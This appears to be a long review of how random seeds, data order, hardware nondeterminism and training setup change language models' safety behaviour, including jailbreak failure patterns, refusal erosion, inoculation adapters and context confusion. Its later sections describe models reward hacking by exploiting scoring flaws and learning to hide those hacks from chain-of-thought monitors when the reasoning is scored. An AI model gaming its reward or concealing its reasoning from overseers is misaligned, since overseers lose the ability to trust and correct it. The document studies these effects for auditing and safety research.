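To check that the attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers copied them from that checkpoint into the previous one, leaving its other weights unchanged. Doing this for up to 16 heads gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance. Evidently, the rest of the earlier network could already do most of the task once it had the right attention patterns.

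Artificial tasks helped explain why finding these patterns takes luck. In one, each output bit depended on a few input bits. With 16 input bits, a small transformer could learn patterns that involved three of them. With 32, it failed to learn most patterns within 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct inputs, the models learned almost at once. Networks with more heads also did better, and the researchers suggest that each head is another chance to find the pattern. This would explain why larger models acquire skills sooner and more reliably.

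A developer may not be able to repeat a lucky result by reusing the same starting weights. When Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten of their city-map models, a run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its data order would work in a new combination.

### Larger models grow more alike, slowly

The strongest reason to expect less variation in large models comes from Fehlauer and colleagues, who tracked how the predictions of *PolyPythias* models with different seeds changed during training. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token s:

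KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

It is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they differ. The researchers averaged it over pairs of five seeds at each size, and found four phases:

| Training steps | Change between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Little change | Predictions remain close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Rapid convergence | How common each token is |
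| 256 to 2,000 | Rapid divergence | How to use the preceding text |
| 2,000 onwards | Slow reconvergence, mainly in larger models | How to use longer contexts |

The third phase is surprising because the models diverged even though they were all getting better at predicting the same target. In the fourth phase, larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started.

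Even at 410 million weights, the predictions of models trained with different seeds differed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the beginning. Their predictions were more alike on grammatical words such as "the". The test covered only 4,662 tokens of mostly English text, so it provides little evidence about other languages.

Answers to exam questions also varied between runs. *PolyPythias* measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5, although average accuracy was generally steady. Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in their loss and unusually poor final scores. Statistics computed from the weights could identify these runs, but reliable predictions of final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

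More recent work extends the comparison to larger models and finds slow progress. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure disagreement by how much the loss falls when they pool several models' predictions. Across several families of public models, disagreement shrinks with the number of weights N roughly as

disagreement ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.12 and 0.20.

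At these rates, making models ten times larger reduces their disagreement by 24% to 37%, and halving it takes between 30 and 360 times as many weights. These figures are approximate for our purposes because some comparisons pair related models rather than models that differ only in seed. Disagreement was higher on specialized material such as chess games and computer-checked proofs, and it fell more slowly for tokens that are hard to predict. As models grow, the errors they all share shrink faster than their disagreement, so disagreement accounts for a growing fraction of the remaining error.

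### What remains unknown about frontier models

Frontier models are far larger than any model in the repeated experiments above, and they probably acquire elementary skills such as copying a sequence on every successful run. The skills that may differ between runs are those that a model of a given size can only just learn. Safety evaluators often test for these skills because they want to know whether a new model has become capable of something dangerous. If one model fails such a test, a second model trained on the same audited data could still pass, so the evaluators would need to test the second model too.

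Nobody appears to have published repeated complete pretraining runs of a frontier model. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, came closer than most by training ten models with 7 billion weights each, changing only the starting weights. The final scores were fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 1.75 points on HumanEval, a much smaller set of programming problems.

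However, these runs stopped after 210 billion tokens, when the models still scored at chance on the standard version of MMLU. The same team trained one model of 13 billion weights for longer, and its MMLU score rose suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. The ten smaller models may all have stopped training too early to show whether they would acquire the skill together, at different times or not at all.

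Other evidence at this scale is more limited. *Physics of Language Models* reports differences of 2 to 4 percentage points in benchmark accuracy between models of 1.3 billion weights, but all of them failed at even simple two-step reasoning, so the experiment could not show whether only some runs acquire it. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three seeds at 3 billion weights and finds average scores within 0.5 points of one another, but its researchers lacked the budget to repeat their other configurations. For safety training, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides repeated runs at 1 billion weights.

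Developers sometimes repeat the last part of pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 made its final OLMo 2 models by averaging the weights of three or four checkpoints from repeats of a late stage, most of which differed only in the order of their data. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models that share more of their training disagree less. Repeating only a late stage therefore probably underestimates how much complete runs would differ, and it cannot show whether a skill that the shared model learned early would have appeared in another complete run.

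## One hundred and fifty safety-trained models and the requests they refuse

Developers train assistants to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Prompts that get a model to comply anyway are called jailbreaks. Safety evaluators collect them into tests, which they usually run on a single checkpoint. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which Chi-Wei Chang and three colleagues published in October 2026, asks whether a second model with the same pretraining data and safety training would fail on the same prompts. The pretraining data substantially affected how often a model failed, but had little effect on which prompts it failed on.

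### Repeated training runs from DataDecide

The experiment needed several complete pretraining runs on each of many datasets, which few research groups can afford. Ai2 had already released such runs as part of *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a developer can choose between datasets by training small models on each and comparing their scores. The release contains 1,050 models, trained on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random seeds for each combination. The recipes start from well-known collections of web pages and other text, then vary the filtering, deduplication or mixture. For example, one omits computer code from the Dolma collection, and another keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational.

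Their results are somewhat encouraging for data auditors, because a recipe's effect on general ability tends to persist as models grow. In about 80% of comparisons, the recipe that gave the better average test score at 150 million weights also did so at 1 billion. But for some recipes, the accuracy of 1-billion-weight models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

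Chang and colleagues took the three largest models for each of the 25 recipes. Each model had trained on 100 billion tokens, and the three for a recipe differed only in their seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave all 75 models the same supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, of which 110,800 concerned safety, followed by preference training. This post-training closely followed the method Ai2 had used for an assistant of the same size. They ran it twice for each model, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

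Every model answered each of 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, because language models generate text partly at random and may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. WildGuard, a language model used as an automatic judge, labelled each of the more than nine million responses as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that WildGuard did not label as refusals.

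### Correcting a correlation for noise

The researchers compared pairs of models by calculating the Pearson correlation between the two models' failure rates across the prompts. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It does not reflect differences in overall level, so it would still be 1 if one model failed exactly five percentage points more often than the other on every prompt.

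Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. A model that would comply with a prompt half the time might easily do so in 8 of 20 attempts, or in 12. Two identical models would therefore have a measured correlation below 1, and the noise could look like a real difference. The researchers removed it with a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

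Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ_a and ρ_b are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation we would expect between its measured failure rates and those from another 20 responses per prompt. To estimate it, the researchers divided each model's responses into two halves and calculated the correlation h between them. Each half contains only ten responses per prompt, so a second formula adjusts the result to 20:

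ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

If h is 0.896, for example, the reliability is 0.945, which is typical of the models trained on the study's main recipe. Among those models, pairs from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, and dividing by 0.945 to correct for noise gives 0.984. For pairs from different runs, the same correction raises the correlation from 0.767 to 0.81. Noise therefore accounts for most of the gap between the measured correlation and 1 for pairs from the same run, but only about a fifth of it for pairs from different runs.

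The correction also passed a direct check, in which the researchers repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same starting model and seed, changing only how the processors divided the work. After correction, the correlation between each original model and its repeat averaged 0.9999.

### Which prompts the models fail on

| What the two models share, besides safety training | Number of pairs | Average corrected correlation |
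|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 300 | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 10,800 | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The averages followed this order for all 25 recipes, and every pair from the same run had a higher correlation than any pair from different runs of one recipe. Chang and colleagues had predicted in writing beforehand that the recipe would matter at least as much as the seed, but the seed mattered more.

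The same pattern appears for individual prompts. A prompt that made one model comply at least nine times in ten had the same effect on another model from the same pretraining run in 75% of cases, on a model from a different run of the same recipe in 61%, and on a model from a different recipe in 59%.

A correlation of 0.811 is still considerable agreement, but much of it comes from some prompts being hard for nearly every model and others being easy. On 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate these effects and subtract them. The remaining differences had a correlation of 0.946 between models from the same run, 0.421 between different runs of one recipe, and 0.365 between different recipes.

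The training data did affect which prompts the models failed on. Models trained on the 3% of documents rated most educational failed on noticeably different prompts from models trained on other recipes. The average correlation between their failures was 0.647, compared with 0.794 between different runs of the 3% recipe. Comparing a model's failures with those of other models from each recipe identified its recipe for 24 of 50 models, when guessing would have got about two. A similar comparison identified a model's pretraining run for all 75 runs.

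WildGuard's errors could have exaggerated the importance of the run, because models from the same run often write nearly identical responses and WildGuard might mislabel both in the same way. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one or how WildGuard had labelled it. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs, before any correction for noise. WildGuard's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203. The 95% interval for the hand-labelled difference runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the hand labels support the direction of the effect but leave its size uncertain.

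### How often the models fail

The recipe mattered much more for the overall rate of failure. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's failure rate over all the adversarial prompts. Differences between recipes accounted for 49% of the variance between models, differences between pretraining runs on the same recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. The seed changes only the order of the examples, but earlier work had found that it can alter a model's harmfulness even when the fine-tuning data is harmless.

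The recipe can affect how often a model fails but hardly affect which prompts it fails on. Suppose two runs on recipe A each fail on 25 of 100 prompts, and two runs on recipe B each fail on 35. We can then use the recipe to predict how many prompts a run will fail on. But if the two runs on recipe A fail on different sets of 25 prompts, we can't use the recipe to predict which ones.

The data is therefore useful evidence of whether a model meets a requirement about average behaviour, such as refusing at least 70% of a standard set of adversarial prompts. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model will refuse one particular kind of request. Even for average behaviour, an auditor could not have worked out the recipes' effects by reading the datasets. The researchers measured those effects by training and testing six models per recipe. After correction for the judge's errors, the recipes'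 average failure rates ranged from 24.6% to 34.7%.

The 49% figure is also uncertain. With only 25 recipes, its 95% interval runs from 12% to 70%, and the interval for the pretraining run, from 16% to 59%, overlaps most of it. The shares also changed with the judge and the type of prompt:

| Judge and prompts | Recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, adversarial prompts | 51% | 31% | 18% |
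| Qwen3Guard, adversarial prompts | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| WildGuard, plain harmful requests | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| WildGuard, harmless requests | 12% | 72% | 16% |

These figures use the judges' uncorrected labels, so the first row differs slightly from the main result. For harmless requests, the figures concern how often a model answers rather than refuses, and the recipe had little influence on that. Under labels from Qwen3Guard, a second automatic judge, the pretraining run had a larger estimated share than the recipe.

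WildGuard's main weakness is that it labels many refusals as compliance. By its labels, the models failed on 52.8% of adversarial prompts on average. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only about half of the responses it labelled as failures were real failures, though it missed very few. Correcting for this lowers the average failure rate to 27.8%. The correction assumes that WildGuard is equally accurate for models from every recipe, but the sample contained only about 16 responses per recipe, too few to test this properly. If WildGuard makes more mistakes on models from some recipes than from others, part of the recipe's 49% share comes from those mistakes.

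### Comparing two recipes with one model each

An assessor might compare two data recipes by testing one model trained on each. Chang and colleagues made every such comparison their models allowed. In 23.4% of them, the two recipes ranked in the opposite order from their averages over all six models per recipe. Choosing at random would give the wrong order half the time.

Errors were most common for recipes with similar failure rates. The order was wrong in 45% of comparisons when their average failure rates were less than one percentage point apart, in 14.8% when they were at least two points apart, and in 0.6% when they were at least eight points apart.

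The reason is that a single model can be some distance from its recipe's average. If an assessor tests n pretraining runs and post-trains each with m seeds, the standard error of the recipe's estimated failure rate is

SE = √( σ_run² / n + σ_post² / (n · m) )

On WildGuard's uncorrected scale, the standard deviation was 2.7 points between pretraining runs (σ_run) and 2.1 points between post-training seeds (σ_post). With one model, the standard error is about 3.4 points. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error in one measurement was about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Three pretraining runs reduce the error to 2 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take 12 runs.

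Repeating only the post-training reduces the error less than repeating the pretraining too. One pretraining run with four post-training seeds leaves an estimated error of 2.9 points, while two pretraining runs with one post-training seed each leave 2.4. But post-training takes far less compute, at about 30 GPU-hours per model in the main experiment, compared with about 745 for a pretraining run.

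### Different safety data and different sizes

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety examples. To test whether the choice of examples mattered, the researchers repeated the post-training of the main recipe's models with an equal number of examples from other public datasets. The pretraining run still made a large difference among the new models. The correlation was 0.966 between models from the same run and 0.788 between models from different runs.

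However, the correlation between two models from the same pretraining run was only 0.558 when their safety data differed. Changing the safety data altered the pattern of failures more than a new pretraining run did, and roughly halved the failure rate, from 49% to 25% by WildGuard's labels. The finding that the run matters more than the data therefore applies only to pretraining data, and only when the safety training stays fixed.

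This gives an auditor a reason to examine safety data closely, but its effects were hard to foresee. The researchers had expected the replacement examples to make the models fail more often. The drop in correlation was also very uneven. The correlation between models from the same run was 0.390 on prompts from one public collection, whose training examples were among those the researchers had removed, and 0.821 on the rest.

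The study's models are also small, and all come from one family with one post-training method. On the main recipe, the difference between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The researchers had predicted a steady decline with size, and these results are at most weak evidence for one. Extending the experiment would take a lot of computing, since each of the ten 7-billion-weight models that Madaan and colleagues trained took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

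### Training again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed alone determines which prompts a model fails on. If it did, a developer could record the seed and reproduce the result. The researchers repeated one of Ai2's pretraining runs twice, using the same code, data, data order and starting weights, then post-trained both new models in the usual way.

The original run and the two repeats, which shared a seed, had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another. The average was 0.814 for runs with different seeds on that recipe and 0.985 for models from the same run, so reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. But on harmless prompts, the runs that shared a seed were less alike than those with different seeds.

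The two repeats used the same equipment as each other, yet their correlation was only 0.851. Hardware nondeterminism had evidently been enough to produce a substantially different model. The divergence from Ai2's model might therefore have arisen even if the researchers had used the same processors and software as Ai2.

In a separate test, the weights of two runs with the same seed differed by about 2.5 parts per million after the first update and by about 2% after 100 updates. After 2,500 updates, the weights of the first full repeat were 86% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. By the end, they were 94% as far. This divergence was not visible in the loss, which stayed close to the average of Ai2's three runs in both repeats.

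Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the cause of this kind of divergence. They copied a partly trained network, made a small change to one copy, and then trained both identically with all other randomness removed. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same change had no such effect later. Pretrained networks were far more stable during fine-tuning, although this varied between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

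In the safety-training results, tiny numerical differences during pretraining led to models that failed on different prompts. The same kind of differences during post-training had no measurable effect on which prompts the models failed, with a correlation of 0.9999 between repeated models. Reinforcement learning may be more sensitive to these differences. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning uses one program to generate answers and another to score them for training, and that if the two disagree about a token's probability, the model no longer trains towards the intended objective. The 150 models had no reinforcement learning, so they provide no evidence about this stage.

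Engineers can eliminate hardware nondeterminism, even for very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes software that performs arithmetic in a fixed order with little overhead. The software would help anyone check a developer's account of a training run by repeating it, but it would not let them predict the outcome from the data.

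## The same data in a different order or under different training settings

In most of the repeated runs described so far, a random shuffle set the order of the data, but developers also choose the order deliberately. Olmo 3, for example, trained first mainly on web text and later on extra mathematics, code and long documents. Training is path-dependent if the final model depends on the order and manner of training, not only on the total data.

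The order of training data can matter even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, dataset A pulls it towards 1, dataset B pulls it towards −1, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way to the current target. One step on A and then one on B takes the weight to 0.1 and then −0.01, while the reverse order takes it to −0.1 and then 0.01. Both models have trained once on each dataset, but each ends slightly closer to the target of the dataset that came last.

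Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, uses a general formula for this gap. After one small step on each dataset,

θ(AB) − θ(BA) ≈ η² · (H_B · g_A − H_A · g_B)

θ(AB) stands for the weights after training on A and then B, and η is the learning rate. The gradient of the loss on A at the starting weights is g_A, and H_A describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. The first term appears because the step on A changes the gradient of the loss on B, and the second term is the same effect when B comes first. In the example, the formula gives 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02, which is exactly the gap between the two results.

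A single swap has a tiny effect because the effect is proportional to η², and η is small. With AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients, the effect is proportional to η and therefore larger. Neither formula predicts how a model's behaviour will change after millions of steps, so finding out takes an experiment.

### Six branches that look alike after fine-tuning

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied how the last part of pretraining affects refusals. They made six copies of an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights at an early checkpoint, after 49 billion tokens of training. Each copy, or branch, then trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source. Two branches used web pages filtered in different ways, one used mathematical web pages and one used synthetic educational text. A fifth used "normative" text about how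 AI systems should behave, including published guidelines and surveys of people's values. The sixth used safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

All six branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same preference training on 60,000 pairs of answers. The preference training used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. The preferences concerned helpfulness, so this stage was not meant to change refusals.

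After supervised fine-tuning, the safety branch refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the main web branch 89.5%. They were also within about a point of each other on general ability and on following instructions, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer either. Preference training then made both refuse less. The researchers call the loss refusal erosion. For branch c on test b, it is

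E_b(c) = R_b(c after supervised fine-tuning) − R_b(c after preference training)

where R_b is the percentage of harmful requests in the test that the model refuses. A branch that simply started with a higher refusal rate would get no credit for it under this measure. The figures below are percentage points, averaged over three seeds:

| Test | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Difference |
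|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web branch ended up refusing about 57% of harmful requests and the safety branch about 64%, although the safety branch had started slightly lower.

An auditor might have guessed that safety text would help, but the other results were harder to predict. The normative text contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. The synthetic educational text gave partial protection, strong on XSTest and weak on AdvBench, and that branch's final refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's (p = 0.59).

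The branches were probably not quite identical before preference training. A statistical test across all six branches gave F = 3.3 (p ≈ 0.04) after supervised fine-tuning and F = 16.4 after preference training. The differences were much clearer after preference training, but three seeds are too few to rule out small differences before it.

### The same text in two orders

The six branches trained on different text, so an auditor who compared their last 500 million tokens would have seen a difference. In their next experiment, Lu and colleagues removed that difference by training two more branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, with 500 million tokens of each. One branch trained on the web text before the safety text, and the other did the reverse. Both then had the usual fine-tuning and preference training.

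| Test | Erosion, safety text last | Erosion, safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The branch with the safety text last lost 21 points of refusal on average, and the branch with it first lost 36. With the safety text first, refusal eroded about as much on AdvBench and XSTest as in the web branch of the main experiment, which had no safety text in its final window, and it eroded more on BeaverTails. Another 500 million tokens of web text was enough to remove the benefit of the safety text.

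A data audit would give the same result for both branches, even if only one met a required refusal rate. An auditor who also had the training schedule could tell the branches apart, but would still need an experiment like this one to know which order was better and by how much.

Part of the gap could come from chance, because the researchers trained each final window only once and used the three seeds only for fine-tuning and later stages. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap. Among Chang and colleagues' 150 safety-trained models, failure rates across complete pretraining runs on the same data had a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, though on other prompts. Lu and colleagues also trained a separate branch that went through the safety text once instead of 2.3 times, and it kept most of the protection.

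Nobody yet knows why the final text has this effect. Preference training changed the weights of the web and safety branches by the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer, so the safety branch did not keep its refusals by changing less overall. The internal direction that earlier research linked to refusal did not clearly distinguish the two branches either.

### Where the effect appears and where it fades

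The same difference appeared under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety branches on 4,000 problems that asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached an accuracy of about 59%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. The arithmetic problems contained no harmful requests, so an auditor would have had no reason to expect them to weaken refusals.

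The result also held for Pythia, another family of models, where the average erosion was 25.3 points for the web branch and 10.5 for the safety branch. That comparison is harder to interpret because the branches started almost five points apart. With a smaller set of preferences, from user votes on a public chatbot site, the difference shrank to 2.3 points. A lower learning rate during preference training reduced the erosion in both branches but kept the gap between them.

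The effect became weaker as the final window became a smaller share of training. The researchers repeated the experiment from later checkpoints, keeping the window at 500 million tokens:

| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of earlier training | Protection from safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

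The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true value could easily be zero. Shrinking the window at the earliest checkpoint had a similar effect. A window of 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but one of 5 million gave almost none.

The last stages of real pretraining are often larger than this. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the last stage was about 0.8% of what came before it, close to the share at which Lu and colleagues found the strongest effect. No one has tested whether that share has the same effect in a model already trained on trillions of tokens, and Olmo 3's final stage had different content.

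The safety branch of the OLMo model also refused more of the harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, and an automatic judge found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. An auditor who learned that safety text came last could therefore expect more refusals from this particular recipe, but not necessarily less harm.

Reordering all the pretraining data can have smaller effects. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on the same 300 billion tokens in several orders. One order was random, and the others were sorted by features of the text, such as how common its words are or how varied its verbs are. Sorting also changed when each source appeared. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, put more code early and more general web text late.

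The models with up to 410 million weights went through the same sequence of learning phases whatever the order of the data, but spent different amounts of time in each phase. The random order made training less stable in the smaller models, and by 410 million weights the differences had narrowed. This is some evidence that order matters less for large models. But Elgaar and Amiri measured stability and accuracy on standard tests, which may not reveal every effect of order. Lu and colleagues' branches also looked alike on standard tests before preference training.

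### Traces of the order inside a model

Researchers can detect traces of training order in the finished model. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion weights on six datasets, one after another. Each dataset contained questions and answers about a different group of famous people, with their names replaced by random strings. The researchers then asked the model new questions about these people and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

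A simple classifier could use the activations to tell people in the first dataset from people in the last with about 90% accuracy. It was tested on people it had not been trained on, so it was detecting something more general than individual names. The researchers then trained the model for another 30 passes over all six datasets mixed together. Nothing in this training required the model to keep the two groups distinct, yet the classifier still scored about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model was trained on the mixture from the start, the classifier did no better than chance.

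The trace is an incomplete record of training. When the researchers retrained the model on an earlier dataset, that dataset then appeared to be the most recent, and the apparent order of the others sometimes changed too. More training on one dataset also made it look more recent.

Sweeney looked for a trace of the training order in the weights. Given two models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, Sweeney used the formula above to identify which order each had followed, and was correct in 92% of cases across four language models. The method required both models, both datasets and the original starting weights, and each model had taken only one training step on each dataset. The trace faded with further training, so the method could not reconstruct the order of an ordinary run.

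### A temporary component that changes what a model learns

A developer can also keep the data and its order fixed and change the model that learns from them. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, do this when a dataset teaches two traits at once and the developer wants only one of them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model. Their method has three steps:

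1. They train one adapter on separate data that shows only the unwanted trait.
2. They freeze this adapter, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the dataset with both traits.
3. They discard the first adapter and keep the second.

During the second step, the combined model already shows the unwanted trait, so learning it again would do little to reduce the loss. The second adapter therefore receives a weaker gradient toward learning it.

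In one test, every training answer was in French, encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount that depended on its position in the word. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 examples began to teach it to write encoded French. With the inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French words.

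In another test, the training answers gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, again in French. Training on bad advice about one narrow subject can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The adapter reduced this misbehaviour, and the model still learned to answer in French.

Across nine tests, the adapters gave the best average balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The uncertainty was too large to say how much better they were than other methods, and stronger suppression usually weakened the wanted trait somewhat. But the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning shows that a model can learn different things from the same dataset, depending on what is attached to the model during training.

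For the extreme-sports test, the researchers trained the adapter on 5,000 ordinary chatbot conversations after having another model rewrite the answers to be extremely misaligned. This text made the final model better behaved, because the researchers later threw the adapter away. Even in a complete audit, an auditor who found the text among the training data would probably conclude that it made the final model worse.

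### Text that a model writes during training

A dataset for reinforcement learning may contain only questions and some way to score the answers. For their arithmetic tasks, Lu and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. In simplified form, the update for one answer is

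θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η · A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is a problem from the dataset, and y is an answer that the model with weights θ(t) has just generated. π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives this answer, and A(y) is positive if the answer scored above average and negative if it scored below. The full method also penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point.

Before the run begins, an auditor can inspect the problems and the scoring program, but not the answers the model will train on, because the model hasn't written them yet. If it writes eight answers to each of 4,000 problems, for instance, one pass produces 32,000 training texts that were not in the dataset. The model's weights affect its answers, and training on those answers changes the weights, so a chance difference between runs can grow. In one run, the model may happen to find a trick that scores well,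 write more answers that use it and train on those too, while in another run on the same problems it may never find the trick.

Instructions the developer adds during training can also change what the model writes. In inoculation prompting, a simpler relative of inoculation adapters, the developer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then drops the instruction afterwards. Riché and colleagues cite a finding that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production reinforcement-learning run. They also cite evidence that the instruction can lead a model to try more of the unwanted strategies during reinforcement learning, which puts more of them into its training text.

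A developer can save the model's answers for an auditor to read after the run. The answers show what the model tried, but the auditor also needs the scores to know which attempts training encouraged. Even with both, it can be hard to explain why a trait became more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring how much different training pressures contribute to such a change.

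### When scoring covers the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem. Developers can penalize this, but if the penalty also depends on what the reasoning says, the model can avoid it either by not hacking or by leaving the hacks out of its reasoning.

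Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements of this effect from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the scoring system could see the model's reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less common, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

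If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks would rise from 11 to 46, about four times as many. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an improvement.

In a comparable run where the scoring system could not see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the drop, although it comes from only two runs. An auditor who read every task in the dataset would not have found the cause, which was the text the scoring system could see.

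A developer can also score a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second such incident at the company. Because the exposure was unintended, even an accurate copy of Anthropic's training plan would not have revealed it. An auditor would have needed records of what the training software actually did.

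## Training examples that pass inspection and still teach unwanted behaviour

Developers commonly filter out harmful examples before fine-tuning a model, and an auditor can check the result by reading what remains. This check works only if acceptable answers in training lead to acceptable answers in use. But researchers have found that a model can apply advice that is right in one setting to another where it is wrong, and that it can pick up another model's preferences from text that never mentions them.

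### Right for a wildlife survey, wrong for a smart home

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned models on answers that suited the questions. One training question was whether a wildlife survey should filter background sounds out of its recordings, and the answer was to keep the raw recordings because better software might later pick out faint calls. The researchers asked Meta's Llama-3-8B, before and after fine-tuning, whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before keeping background sounds from people's houses. Before fine-tuning, the model recommended getting consent. Afterwards, it recommended preserving the raw audio, pointed out that background noise can reveal when someone is at home, and did not mention consent.

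The researchers call this context confusion. They looked for it in three pairs of domains, with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each pair. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion weights each. The last two columns give the range across those models.

| Domain | Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Selecting animals for breeding by sex | Fair treatment of people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
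| Privacy | Keeping and sharing research data | Personal data from apps and devices | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | Factual accounts of boxing, combat and animals leaping from cliffs | Keeping people safe | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

One OpenAI model wrote the examples and another judged them, scoring each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100. The researchers removed any training example that scored 70 or above, generally fewer than 1%. An auditor using the same judge and threshold would therefore have approved all the remaining examples.

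General safety tests would have missed most of the unwanted behaviour too. On a standard test for emergent misalignment, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers at most 2% of the time. Training on animal breeding data made the models worse on gender equality but had much less effect on privacy or physical safety.

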